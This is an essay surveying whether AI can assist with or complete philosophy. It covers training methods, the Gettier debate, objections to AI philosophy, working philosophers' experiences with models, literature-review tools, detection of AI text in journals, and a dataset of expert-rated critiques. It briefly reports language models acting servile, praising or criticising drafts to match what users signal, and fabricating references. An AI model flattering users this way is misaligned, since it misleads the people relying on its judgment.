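# Whether AI can assist with philosophy without being able to complete it

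## What would it mean for AI to assist philosophy, and what would it mean to finish it?

Philosophy is the study of very general questions, such as what knowledge is, whether people have free will and what makes an action wrong. Philosophers pursue these questions mostly by argument. Some now use artificial intelligence (AI) in their research, and philosophers disagree about how much it can contribute. One common position is that AI can help with philosophy by clarifying concepts, finding objections and mapping debates, but could not complete it.

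People who deny that AI could complete philosophy often mean different things. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl doubted that the language models then in prospect would write philosophy good enough and new enough to interest human readers, though he thought them already useful for mapping the literature. Dan Kaufman, whose polemic Leiter (2026) published as *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, is largely dismissive of AI even as a helper. One reason is that he thinks philosophy was never heading for an agreed "pile of truths", however good the software. Clay and Ontiveros are more enthusiastic, and *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* compares the likely effect of AI on the field to that of writing. But they discuss only tools for human philosophers and set aside machines that would do philosophy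 themselves.

### Language models

The AI in this dispute is nearly always a large language model, a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as $\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the summed log-probability of each token given the ones before it, which can be high whether or not the text is true.

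Later stages of training shape what the model does with this ability. In training on human feedback, people rank the model's outputs, a second model learns from the rankings to score new outputs, and developers adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). Training on verifiable rewards replaces the second model with an automatic check, such as one that gives 1 if the final answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls this the de facto method for mathematics and code, where such checks exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from work after the prediction stage. This matters for philosophy because it mostly has no list of correct answers to check against.

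### One question, worked through

An AI could be good at some parts of philosophical work and hopeless at others. Clay and Ontiveros name six tasks that AI tools might improve: locating alternatives to one's position, finding relevant literature, detecting errors in reasoning, having new thoughts, formulating worthwhile questions, and supporting claims with arguments. Their list doesn't separately include weighing arguments against each other or reaching a verdict, and finishing depends on both. A breakdown that includes them would list posing a question, clarifying terms, reconstructing arguments, finding objections and counterexamples, building theories, weighing considerations, and reaching a verdict. The modern debate about knowledge contains all of these.

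Philosophers ask what it takes to know something. True belief is not enough, since someone who guesses tails for no particular reason and turns out to be right was only lucky. Philosophers therefore look for a further condition, traditionally justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains that the project concerns knowing that something is so, rather than knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle, and that its goal is a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

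Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) begins with the definition it challenges: a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. Gettier treats Roderick Chisholm's account, which requires "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer's, which requires "the right to be sure", as versions of this definition. He then states two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if S is justified in believing P, and accepts Q because S has correctly deduced it from P, then S is justified in believing Q.

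In one of Gettier's counterexamples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and, by the assumptions above, justified. It is not knowledge, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he never counted. Gettier's other case works the same way. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

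In both cases Smith reasons through a false step, which suggests adding a fourth condition, that the person did not infer the belief from anything false. Philosophers call this the "no false premises" or "no false lemmas" condition. The best-known case against it comes from Alvin Goldman in 1976. Henry is driving through a county full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and justified, and he did not infer it from a false premise, since he simply looked. Yet he does not seem to know that it is a barn, because he was only lucky to be looking at the real one.

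More repairs and counterexamples followed. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski argued that this process would never end for analyses of this kind, and in effect gave a method for producing the counterexamples. She starts with any extra condition that does not itself guarantee truth, describes someone who meets it and has a justified but false belief, and then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary, who has good eyesight, sees her husband's brother in the living room and mistakes him for her husband. If her husband is elsewhere, her belief that he is in the living room is false. If he is in the room too, her belief is true, but she still does not know that he is there.

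Philosophers stop agreeing at the weighing stage. Ernest Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, and says people react otherwise because Henry lacks a further, reflective kind of knowledge. Timothy Williamson thinks it was a mistake to try to break knowledge into parts, because knowledge is more basic than the proposed parts. Edward Craig starts from the purpose of the concept, which he takes to be picking out reliable informants, and tolerates some counterexamples. These philosophers differ over how much a reaction to an odd case should count against an otherwise good theory, and one more odd case is unlikely to change any of their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

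Some of these tasks are easier to automate than others. Zagzebski's recipe is close to an algorithm, and a system that writes clear English could apply it to each new analysis, but nobody has a recipe for deciding whether Sosa is right about Henry.

### Four levels of achievement

"Helping" and "finishing" leave a lot of room between them, and it is worth marking two stages on the way.

Assisting means making a person's work faster or better while the person supplies the philosophy. A search tool would assist an epistemologist by finding the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara's example of people who see a mirage where there happens to be water under a rock. Contributing means supplying some of the philosophical content, even if it is routine, such as using Zagzebski's recipe to construct a counterexample to a newly published analysis of knowledge. An original advance is a new argument,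 distinction, counterexample or theory that specialists have reason to take up. Settling a question means reaching an answer that well-informed inquirers have sufficient reason to accept and no longer need to debate. Finishing philosophy would mean settling its questions, or at least the main ones.

Gettier's paper is an original advance, but it did not settle what knowledge is. Gettier did not try to do that. He concluded only that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. His paper came close to settling that narrower point, since few epistemologists now accept the justified-true-belief analysis, although a minority of philosophers still do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, epistemologists usually agree that the challenge shows something about knowledge, but not on exactly what.

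The paper was also less new than its reputation suggests. Besides Dharmottara, the fourteenth-century philosopher Peter of Mantua had a similar case, and *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions back to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. If a three-page paper with unnoticed medieval forerunners counts as an original advance, it would be unfair to deny an AI the same credit merely because someone can find a precedent.

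### Four objections

Four separate arguments lead to the conclusion that AI cannot complete philosophy. The capability objection is about what AI lacks:

1. Settling philosophical questions, or even making original advances on them, requires originality, judgment or experience.
2. AI lacks at least one of these.
3. So AI cannot do that part of philosophy.

The case against AI completing philosophy depends on which ability AI is said to lack. Noichl focused on reasoning. When he had language models debate philosophy with each other, they repeated stale commonplaces and struggled to apply a pattern of argument in an unfamiliar domain. He also warned that public predictions about what AI will never do tend to need correcting within months, and this happened with one of his own examples. He had complained that models could not reliably tell him which European countries begin with Q, but OpenAI's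 o1-preview, released a few weeks after he wrote the essay, correctly answered that there are none. He still thought his argument held. Kaufman's objection concerns experience, and more training would not obviously answer it. He argues that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, and asks how software can help anyone understand what it cannot feel or care about.

The checking objection would apply even to a very able AI:

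1. People can train an AI to answer a kind of question correctly, or trust its answers, only if someone can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.
2. Nobody can verify the answers to philosophical questions.
3. So people can neither train an AI to answer them nor trust it when it does.

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that it may be possible to build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but calls unverifiability the biggest part of the challenge. The blogger puts the chance that people could in principle build such AI at perhaps 60%, though this is one person's guess.

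The open-endedness objection does not mention machines until its last line:

1. To complete philosophy would be to settle its main questions.
2. Nobody can settle those questions.
3. So nobody can complete philosophy, and that includes AI.

Kaufman uses history to support the second premise. He writes that credible disagreement on every significant subject has lasted for millennia, and that theories come back after they have supposedly been refuted.

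The understanding objection moves the goal from the answer to the person who has it:

1. Philosophy aims at a person's own understanding.
2. Nobody can come to understand something by having someone else do the thinking.
3. So AI cannot complete philosophy on anyone's behalf, even if all its answers are right.

Levine similarly argues in *why the humanities could never be automated* that if the purpose of the humanities is to attend to other people, and not to determine truth, we cannot outsource the thinking to machines. A commenter on Leiter's blog argues more modestly that even if the aim is to accumulate truths, grasping something through their own effort may be more valuable to philosophers than the time they would save by using AI.

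These arguments are independent of each other. Better models could defeat the capability objection without affecting the others. The open-endedness objection applies equally to humans, so it doesn't show that AI is less able than humans to complete philosophy. The checking objection applies partly to humans, who also can't look up whether a philosophical claim is true, but only AI developers have to build a training signal. The understanding objection would still apply to an AI that had every answer and could prove them all.

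### What would refute the thesis

The view that AI can assist with philosophy but not complete it is easiest to hold by betting that the models will stay mediocre. A much stronger version grants that AI may come to perform every task short of the verdict as well as the best philosophers do, and regularly make original advances. On this view, AI still could not finish philosophy, because nobody could confirm its verdicts, because there are no final verdicts to reach, or because philosophers want more than a verdict. Bentham's Bulldog describes something close to this as a lower bound on how good AI philosophy could get: systems that formulate objections and distil claims better than any human, but probably still do not converge on the hardest questions. The optimist and the sceptic disagree about whether AI would improve beyond that point.

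Different evidence would refute each version of the claim. A single case would refute the claim that AI cannot make an original advance, such as a counterexample that specialists took up on its merits and that came from the AI, not from the person prompting it. That case would leave open whether AI can settle any philosophical question. The claim that work on beauty or obligation requires experience would fail if an AI with no feelings produced work on either subject that specialists had reason to take up on its merits.

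To refute the checking version, someone would have to show either that people can tell better philosophical answers from worse ones without an answer key, or that a way of reasoning that proves reliable on checkable questions stays reliable on the others. The second would be hard to show, since nobody can run the test on the questions that matter. A quicker reply is that people already know many things they cannot verify. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. If people know that these stars exist, lack of verification alone cannot disqualify an answer.

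If anyone settled even one main question, that would refute the open-endedness version in its sweeping form. A commenter replying to Kaufman thinks this has happened several times, citing the questions of whether matter consists of atoms and what motion is. The commenter thinks people overlook these cases because such questions then move into the sciences. The understanding version would fail if people sometimes have good reason to want a philosophical answer that they cannot follow. It would also fail if an AI could explain its answer well enough that people came to follow it, as a good teacher does.

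The claim that AI assists philosophy could also turn out to be false. Clay and Ontiveros count philosophy as progressing when philosophers come to hold more philosophical truths or get closer to them. If philosophers using AI published twice as much but got no closer to the truth about anything, AI would not have assisted them by that measure.

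## Which philosophical tasks does AI help with today?

Clay and Ontiveros made their case for AI tools in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Their comparison with writing begins with a disaster: every book, article and notebook disappears overnight. Living philosophers would lose a great deal at once and later ones would inherit less, because writing spares philosophers from relying on memory and lets them argue with people who are far away or dead. Clay and Ontiveros think AI could bring a gain of similar size, and they argue for it in three steps:

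1. Philosophers with the right AI tools would be significantly better at the field's main tasks, such as finding literature, detecting errors and having new thoughts.
2. If so, they would be significantly more likely to reach philosophical truths, or to get further along the way to them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers do either of these things.

They conclude that philosophy would probably progress significantly more with the tools than without them. The third premise is a definition of progress they take from the philosopher Lewis Ross. It concerns the whole field, so one isolated thinker getting nearer the truth does not count as progress. It also allows for partial progress, and their examples are the same tasks as in the first premise. This makes the second premise true almost by definition, since anyone who gets better at finding literature has already made partial progress.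 The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, a claim about software that people can check.

Some of the tools Clay and Ontiveros describe are mundane, such as a program that scans a draft and suggests papers or objections. Others would summarise a literature, relate positions to each other or translate arguments into logic. A simulation tool would answer questions as the moral philosopher Philippa Foot might have, and Clay and Ontiveros think it would be useful even if it understood nothing. Because a human philosopher uses each of these tools, their argument supports the claim that AI can assist with philosophy but doesn't bear on whether AI could complete it.

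### What philosophers complained about in 2024

An early study of whether working philosophers wanted this help had discouraging results. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 departments at doctoral universities in the United States, and sought a wide range of specialisms. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how each philosopher works and what they thought of language models. Those who had barely used one tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic they chose. The researchers then looked for common themes in the recordings and transcripts.

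Some interviewees thought the models had limited uses, such as teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic. None thought the models could reliably and conveniently help with the parts of their work that need critical thinking. They called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

Many of the complaints were about the models' neutrality. Their answers were vague where philosophers want precision, and when an interviewee pointed out a problem, the model would offer a plausible correction that did not fix it. Several interviewees found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself. On controversial subjects, the models tended to present every side without choosing one. They also did not remember earlier sessions, so they could not build on previous discussions.

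Interviewees also complained that the models were servile and lacked curiosity, and a few would have liked them to be hostile. Philosophers often start a conversation hoping to find a clear question, and a system that waits for instructions and returns a finished answer is of little use for that. One interviewee said that a conversation with a model could only be like an interview, because it never asked what they thought or admitted to being puzzled.

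Ye and colleagues based their selfhood-initiative model on these complaints. Selfhood is the ability to keep perspectives, beliefs and memories over time and to judge consistently from them. Initiative is the ability to set goals, which may differ from the user's, and to act on them. The model is meant to explain why philosophers get more from colleagues and books than from AI, and it gives designers three combinations of the two abilities to aim for.

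| | Selfhood | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | high | varies |
| Texts | varies | high |
| Language models in 2024 | low | low |
| Interlocutor | high | high |
| Monitor | low | high |
| Respondent | high | low |

Texts rate high on initiative because the author's aims determine a book's direction whatever the reader wants, which stretches the definition a bit. The last three rows are roles that future AI might play. The Interlocutor would be closest to a colleague. It would take positions, ask its own questions, steer away from some lines of inquiry and change its mind when the user made a reasonable point. The Monitor would have no position to defend and would interrupt with alternatives. In the paper's illustration, it comments on a passage by Peter Singer, who argues that people ought to prevent bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral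 importance. It asks in one comment whether Singer's idea of moral importance assumes that everything has a relative utility. The Respondent would react to a draft from a particular standpoint, to show the author how an opponent might object to it or misread it. It resembles the simulated Foot, but its views would also have to stay consistent between sessions.

Twenty-one people are too few to represent the whole profession, and any who first tried GPT-4 during the interview were giving first impressions. But the complaints are specific enough to compare with what philosophers have reported since.

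### Clarifying claims and reconstructing arguments

The philosopher Eric Steinhart had read about half a dozen papers by the physicist Xiao-Gang Wen, who treats space as an ocean of quantum bits, but could not tell where the established science stopped and the speculation began. He asked the free version of GPT-5, which sorted Wen's programme into established, fairly secure and purely speculative parts. Steinhart reports that he then went back to the papers and found that the answer fitted them, in a comment on *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*, a February 2026 post on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. He knew enough physics to follow and check the explanation but not enough to have written it, which may be the ideal position for a user.

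A commenter on the same post uses AI as a private tutor and says they have learned "tons of stuff" without verifying it. They reason that a mistake would usually clash with something else they know. That safeguard is weak in philosophy, where a plausible misreading of an argument can fit everything else a person believes. Daniel Weltman, another philosopher in the discussion, wrote that apart from computer code he had hardly ever read any AI output worth his time.

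Philipp Koralus, a professor of philosophy and AI, is more positive. In a January 2026 lecture at the University of Oxford, he said that he routinely uses AI to clarify his views in theoretical philosophy and to figure out arguments. But he worries that when AI works well, people become more productive the higher up it enters their chain of judgment, and at some point the judgment is no longer theirs. He calls this "autocomplete for life".

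Reconstructing an argument means finding its premises and showing how the conclusion follows from them. In 2024, Noichl informally tested Claude Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on tasks of this kind. The models restated classic arguments and thought experiments reasonably well but unevenly, and they had trouble keeping a long argument true and consistent. Classic arguments are an easy test because the training text contains many reconstructions of them. A newly published paper with an unstated premise would be a harder test.

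An example from Clay and Ontiveros shows which part of the task is difficult. The premises are that it is possible for an exact physical copy of a person to lack consciousness, and that if this is possible, eliminative materialism (roughly, the view that ordinary mental states such as beliefs do not exist) is false. The conclusion is that eliminative materialism is false. If "possible" means the same thing both times, the conclusion follows, and any logic program can confirm this. If it means "imaginable" in the first premise and "really possible" in the second, the argument fails, but the program cannot detect this once someone has replaced both phrases with the letter P. Clay and Ontiveros hope that AI will catch such shifts of meaning, which would require it to interpret the premises before translating them into symbols.

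### Raising objections

One user in the forum thread *How to use AI effectively to do philosophy* (2025) gets criticism of draft posts by telling the model that somebody else wrote them. The user says the model aims to please, so it is too gentle with a draft when told the user wrote it. The user also says that with the right prompt it will usually find interesting and novel angles. Banno, a contributor to the thread, gave ChatGPT the opening post with the preface "Look at this rubbish, by Fred" and offered the result to people struggling to think of a counter-argument.

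The trick relies on the same servility that the philosophers complained about in 2024. If a model tends to praise a draft when the user wants praise and criticise it when the user calls it rubbish, the mere fact that it raised objections isn't evidence that the draft has a problem. The author still has to decide which objections are good.

### Which complaints have later models answered?

The complaint about memory mostly no longer applies. It concerned the chat products more than the models, and OpenAI and other companies have added memory that carries over between conversations. The complaint about refusing to judge applies less often than it did. GPT-5 gave Steinhart a verdict on each part of Wen's work, though calling physics speculative is less controversial than taking a side on abortion. Servility was still a problem in October 2025, as the need to invent Fred shows.

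Initiative is harder to assess. Newer models can work for much longer without supervision. In February 2026, the philosophers Himmelreich and Meyer noted in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* that the longest tasks the best model could complete at least half the time had grown in a year from 56 minutes to about 6.5 hours, measured by how long a human expert would take. But those were software tasks, and they add that nobody knows how much AI improved at philosophical ones. Working for hours on an assigned question also doesn't show the curiosity that the interviewees found lacking.

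The closest thing to a follow-up is *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study that interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025. The participants also rated philosophical responses without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports that the interviews and the ratings differed. In the interviews, participants at first resisted AI, then treated it as a useful instrument, and later argued on principle that it does not really philosophise, even as their opinion of its formal competence rose. In the blind ratings, they credited it with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers.

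Weinberg suggests that this may be partly stubborn goalpost-moving. The researchers more kindly suggest that the study made participants think harder about which parts of philosophy are irreducibly human. The study had only sixteen participants, and rating an answer as original falls well short of specialists taking up a new argument. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the 2024 interviews, because the people who tried GPT-4 knew they were talking to a machine.

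### Reviewing literature

General chatbots have a bad record with references. William Walters and Esther Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the 222 works cited in papers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did not exist. Newer models do better, but false references still reach journals. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas against the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that permits performance-enhancing drugs. As Gibson (2026) recounts in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, Ognjen Arandjelović then alleged in the rival journal *Bioethics* that some of the article's references were fabricated and others did not support the claims attached to them, which he saw as a clear sign of AI involvement. The editorial in the same issue claimed that the publisher's automated reference check would have stopped the article before peer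 review.

Himmelreich and Meyer built PhilLit, a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude, to avoid the first of these errors. The user enters a topic or question, and PhilLit searches academic sources including PhilPapers (an index of philosophy publications), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and several general databases. It then writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around the main debates and positions, and compiles an annotated bibliography. A separate step compares each title, author, year and page range with database records and deletes any detail it can't confirm. The bibliography may therefore have gaps, but Himmelreich and Meyer say it won't contain anything invented.

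The check does not cover Arandjelović's other complaint. A real paper with the right page numbers passes even if the overview misstates its argument, and a reader who is new to the topic is unlikely to notice. Himmelreich and Meyer write that a good review must interpret its sources accurately and cover the field, and that they don't yet know how well PhilLit does either. When they announced it, they were still recruiting philosophers for two validation studies to test it on topics the participants already knew well. They estimated that a review would cost $9 to $13. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who tried it straight away, paid a little over $20 for his first run, in which a setup problem cut off part of the search.

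The post drew 75 comments, many of them about whether philosophers should want such a tool. Alexei Kazakov asked whether a novelist would want AI to read and summarise fiction for them. David Wallace answered that someone trying to cure cancer would happily let AI summarise the research so far. He thinks the dispute is about whether people do philosophy to become better people or to increase collective human understanding, and that in the second case they should judge AI by its results. Chappell likes PhilLit because he enjoys writing and arguing but not searching for papers. A commenter called Marketeer expected people to use it to cite even more work they hadn't read. Himmelreich replied that he was reading more after a month or two with a version of the tool.

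A week later, Daily Nous reported an experiment Kelly Truelove had run on the discussion. Truelove gave ChatGPT the post, asked it to predict the comments, and then had it compare its prediction with the real ones. ChatGPT had predicted curiosity, doubts about reliability and some worry about professional norms, but it underestimated how many people would treat a search tool as a threat to the meaning of their work. After seeing the comments, it correctly identified the disagreement about the purpose of philosophy, but Wallace had already stated that in the thread. One reader remarked that anyone could get as much by spending the same time reading the comments.

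### Mapping positions

Noichl thinks AI has most to offer philosophers in surveying whole fields, which nobody can easily read in full. He proposes that AI should help philosophers orient themselves (a phrase he borrows from Kant) instead of philosophising for them. He pictures philosophy as a net of linked arguments in which accepting or denying one premise opens some positions and closes others. Philosophers maintain this net together, but each writes essays that add to one small part of it, and nobody maps the whole. Because language models in 2024 were already good at moderately difficult language tasks and could repeat them thousands of times, Noichl treats mapping as a lower bound on what AI can do for philosophy, one that doesn't depend on any forecast about its reasoning.

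He tested the idea on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. He collected the open-access papers that the archive PhilArchive lists under that heading. He then added articles from the last 20 years in ten well-regarded English-language journals if they mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning. After he removed unreadable files, papers in other languages and texts that were not philosophy, 1,025 full articles remained.

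Noichl then used two models to extract the positions. The first, GLiNER, picks out phrases of a specified kind, in this case philosophical theories, positions and named arguments. Its suggestions were rough and included "schools of thought" and "human nature is bad". He passed them to GPT-4o along with the articles, partly to keep the names consistent. For each position, GPT-4o recorded a label, a definition drawn from the text, a number from −1 (the author argues against it) to 1 (the author argues for it), and the passage that showed the author's stance. This produced 6,059 distinct positions.

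To make the map, Noichl linked each article to its nearest neighbours, first by the positions it defended and rejected and then by similarity of meaning, measured with another language model. He merged the two networks and laid out the result in two dimensions with standard software. Papers on the same theme ended up close together, with small gaps between groups that took opposite sides. A clustering algorithm outlined the groups, and coloured labels marked the positions defended or rejected in each group.

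The map's layout made sense, with philosophy of mind at the upper left, the moral status of AI towards the right and AI's effects on society at the bottom. The map also showed real disputes. Some clusters contained views that accept John Searle's Chinese room argument, which concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that deny the mind is a kind of computation. Others contained the opposite views.

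Noichl's main evidence that the method works is that the map looks right to someone who knows the field. He gives no figure for how often GPT-4o got an author's stance wrong. Nearly six distinct positions per paper seems high, and some may be the same view under different names. Readers could check any single entry against the stored passages. A map like this could save a newcomer weeks and show that two groups of authors are not addressing each other's arguments, but it would not settle which group is right about the Chinese room.

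### How much published philosophy involves AI?

Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, tried to measure how common this is, which individual reports can't show. He gathered texts of at least 1,500 words, dating from 2021 onwards, from four public sources: 196 papers from the journal *Philosophers' Imprint*, 372 from the journal *Ergo*, and 4,723 from the PhilSci-Archive and 29,954 from PhilArchive, which are mainly preprint servers. His chart of published philosophy covers 11,954 papers, and the share scoring above an AI-text detector's threshold rises after 2022 to about 12% in 2026.

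The detector, MELD, is a language model that its developers trained further on texts known to be human-written or AI-written. It compares each token with stored examples of human writing and of writing by different families of AI, and turns the comparisons into a score. For each source, Noichl set the score above which a text counts as AI-written so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. MELD's developers report that at this false-positive rate it catches 99.7% of the AI texts in their own test set.

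These error rates allow a rough correction. If $p$ is the true share of AI text, $s$ the fraction of it that the detector catches and $f$ the fraction of human text that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

$$ps + (1-p)f.$$

With 12% flagged, $f = 0.01$ and $s = 0.997$, the true share is about 11%. But $s$ may be lower in practice. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three other detectors on passages in which AI imitated a particular author. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientific writing, compared with at most 0.7% of plain AI text. If MELD missed a quarter of AI-written philosophy, the true share would be about 15%. The false-positive rate could also have changed if philosophers who read a lot of AI prose have begun to write like it.

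Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) tells referees not to use AI detectors, partly because of their questionable accuracy, while Noichl thinks the best ones have become fairly reliable over the past year. These views are partly compatible, since a 1% error rate does little harm to an estimate for a whole field but could ruin an innocent author, and Noichl says he is not trying to judge individuals. His figure is close to one from biomedicine. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (She) used a different detector and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of papers from 2025.

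The 12% figure covers a very broad range of AI use. Noichl looked for any text that a model had produced or processed, so Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes the 12% as philosophy with "some AI assistance". That could include a finished paper that its author had a model translate or polish, as well as the mostly AI-written article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published in August 2026 (Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*). Licon (2026), in *Have Pen, Laptop, and ChatGPT, Will Publish*, gives ChatGPT set roles in his writing and calls the result "neither purely human nor AI-written". The figure is also provisional, because the service that supplied the PhilArchive papers had only about a third of its 2026 records available.

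The estimate also misses most of the help described above. If a philosopher uses AI to find papers, test a reconstruction and collect objections, but writes every sentence alone, a detector has nothing to find. Asking authors would not reliably reveal this help either. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that only 76 of more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI writing tools. One commenter on the PhilLit post said that disclosure would wreck a philosopher's chances with hostile editors and reviewers. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, does track the AI assistance in his own work, but he is an exception.

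A count of AI-assisted papers also can't show that the assistance made them better, which Clay and Ontiveros's first premise requires. The philosopher Simon Goldstein wants authors to disclose their methods so that others can learn from them. He wrote under the PhilLit post that he had not yet seen any good philosophy that would have been significantly worse without AI.

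## How well do AI models judge philosophical arguments?

A philosopher who asks a model for ten objections to a draft still has to decide which of them are any good. If the model could also do that, it would be a much better assistant, and it would be harder to argue that AI lacks philosophical judgment. This ability is hard to test because a test compares the model's answers with correct ones, and nobody has the correct answers to questions such as whether people have free will.

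Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues got around this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (dated September 2025, posted July 2026) by testing models on a smaller task than reaching a verdict. The paper concerns what they call conceptual questions, where nobody can realistically look up the answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether humans have free will is one example, while whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not. Some subjects involve both conceptual and other questions. For example, what makes a voting rule fair is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of requirements for voting rules is consistent is a mathematical one.

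Cooper and colleagues start from the idea that arguments about conceptual questions are easier to judge than answers to them. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that most people's reactions to trolley cases, where saving several people means killing one, depend on more than the consequences, and that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Alice and Bob may never agree about utilitarianism, but they could agree that both objections are sensible, that the trolley objection is more central and that the infinity objection is harder to rebut. They could also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice was only talking about finite cases. Because an objection is easier to grade when the grader knows its target, every critique in the dataset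 responds to a particular text.

In support, Cooper and colleagues point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. They also assume that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions, because people normally use arguments this way. That assumption may be optimistic. Most epistemologists would presumably rate Gettier's counterexamples very highly as a critique of the justified-true-belief analysis, but they still disagree about what knowledge is.

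### What the experts rated

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, which Cooper and colleagues call positions. They took positions from books, blogs, magazines, online forums and volunteers' philosophy coursework, wrote some themselves and had language models write others. The subjects include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated many, had the best AI judges rate them all, and picked from those that the judges disagreed on.

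Six people supplied 1,458 ratings between them. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active rater, did 211. A short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
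- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue: whether it sticks to one objection.
- Overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the fraction by which it should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. For example, a position might hold that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers the chance of Z from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality and the product are both about 1/3.

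The overall score starts from this product and moves up or down for insight, clarity and mistakes. A perfect refutation in muddled prose might get only 0.5. Appeals to authority get no credit for strength, so a critique of dualism that only reports that most philosophers reject it would score 0. Including bad arguments alongside a good one lowers the correctness score but usually not the strength score, since the good argument still weakens the position it criticizes.

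### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is about the gap between "is" and "ought". According to a principle usually traced to David Hume, purely factual premises can never entail a moral conclusion. The position offers a counterexample with characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
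3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion is a moral claim that follows from the premises. Premise 1 seems to state a fact about what someone thinks, and premise 2 a fact about how reliable her beliefs are. If both premises really are factual, Hume's principle is false.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought", but the word appears only in a report of Aunt Dahlia's opinion. Someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations could accept premise 1, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Premise 1 is therefore factual, and the critique fails. Three experts gave the critique full marks for centrality, since a moral claim hidden in the premises would ruin the argument, but 0, 0 and 0.10 for strength. Their overall scores were 0, 0 and 0.05.

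Another critique is that premise 2 contains the moral claim. If Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, premise 2 is true only if he really ought to. For the argument to work, premise 2 must include the claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. Someone who denies all obligations but accepts premise 1 would have to reject premise 2. The experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 implies no obligations by itself, since it could be true even if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs. But according to premise 1 she has one, and the argument needs premise 2 to guarantee that this belief is true.

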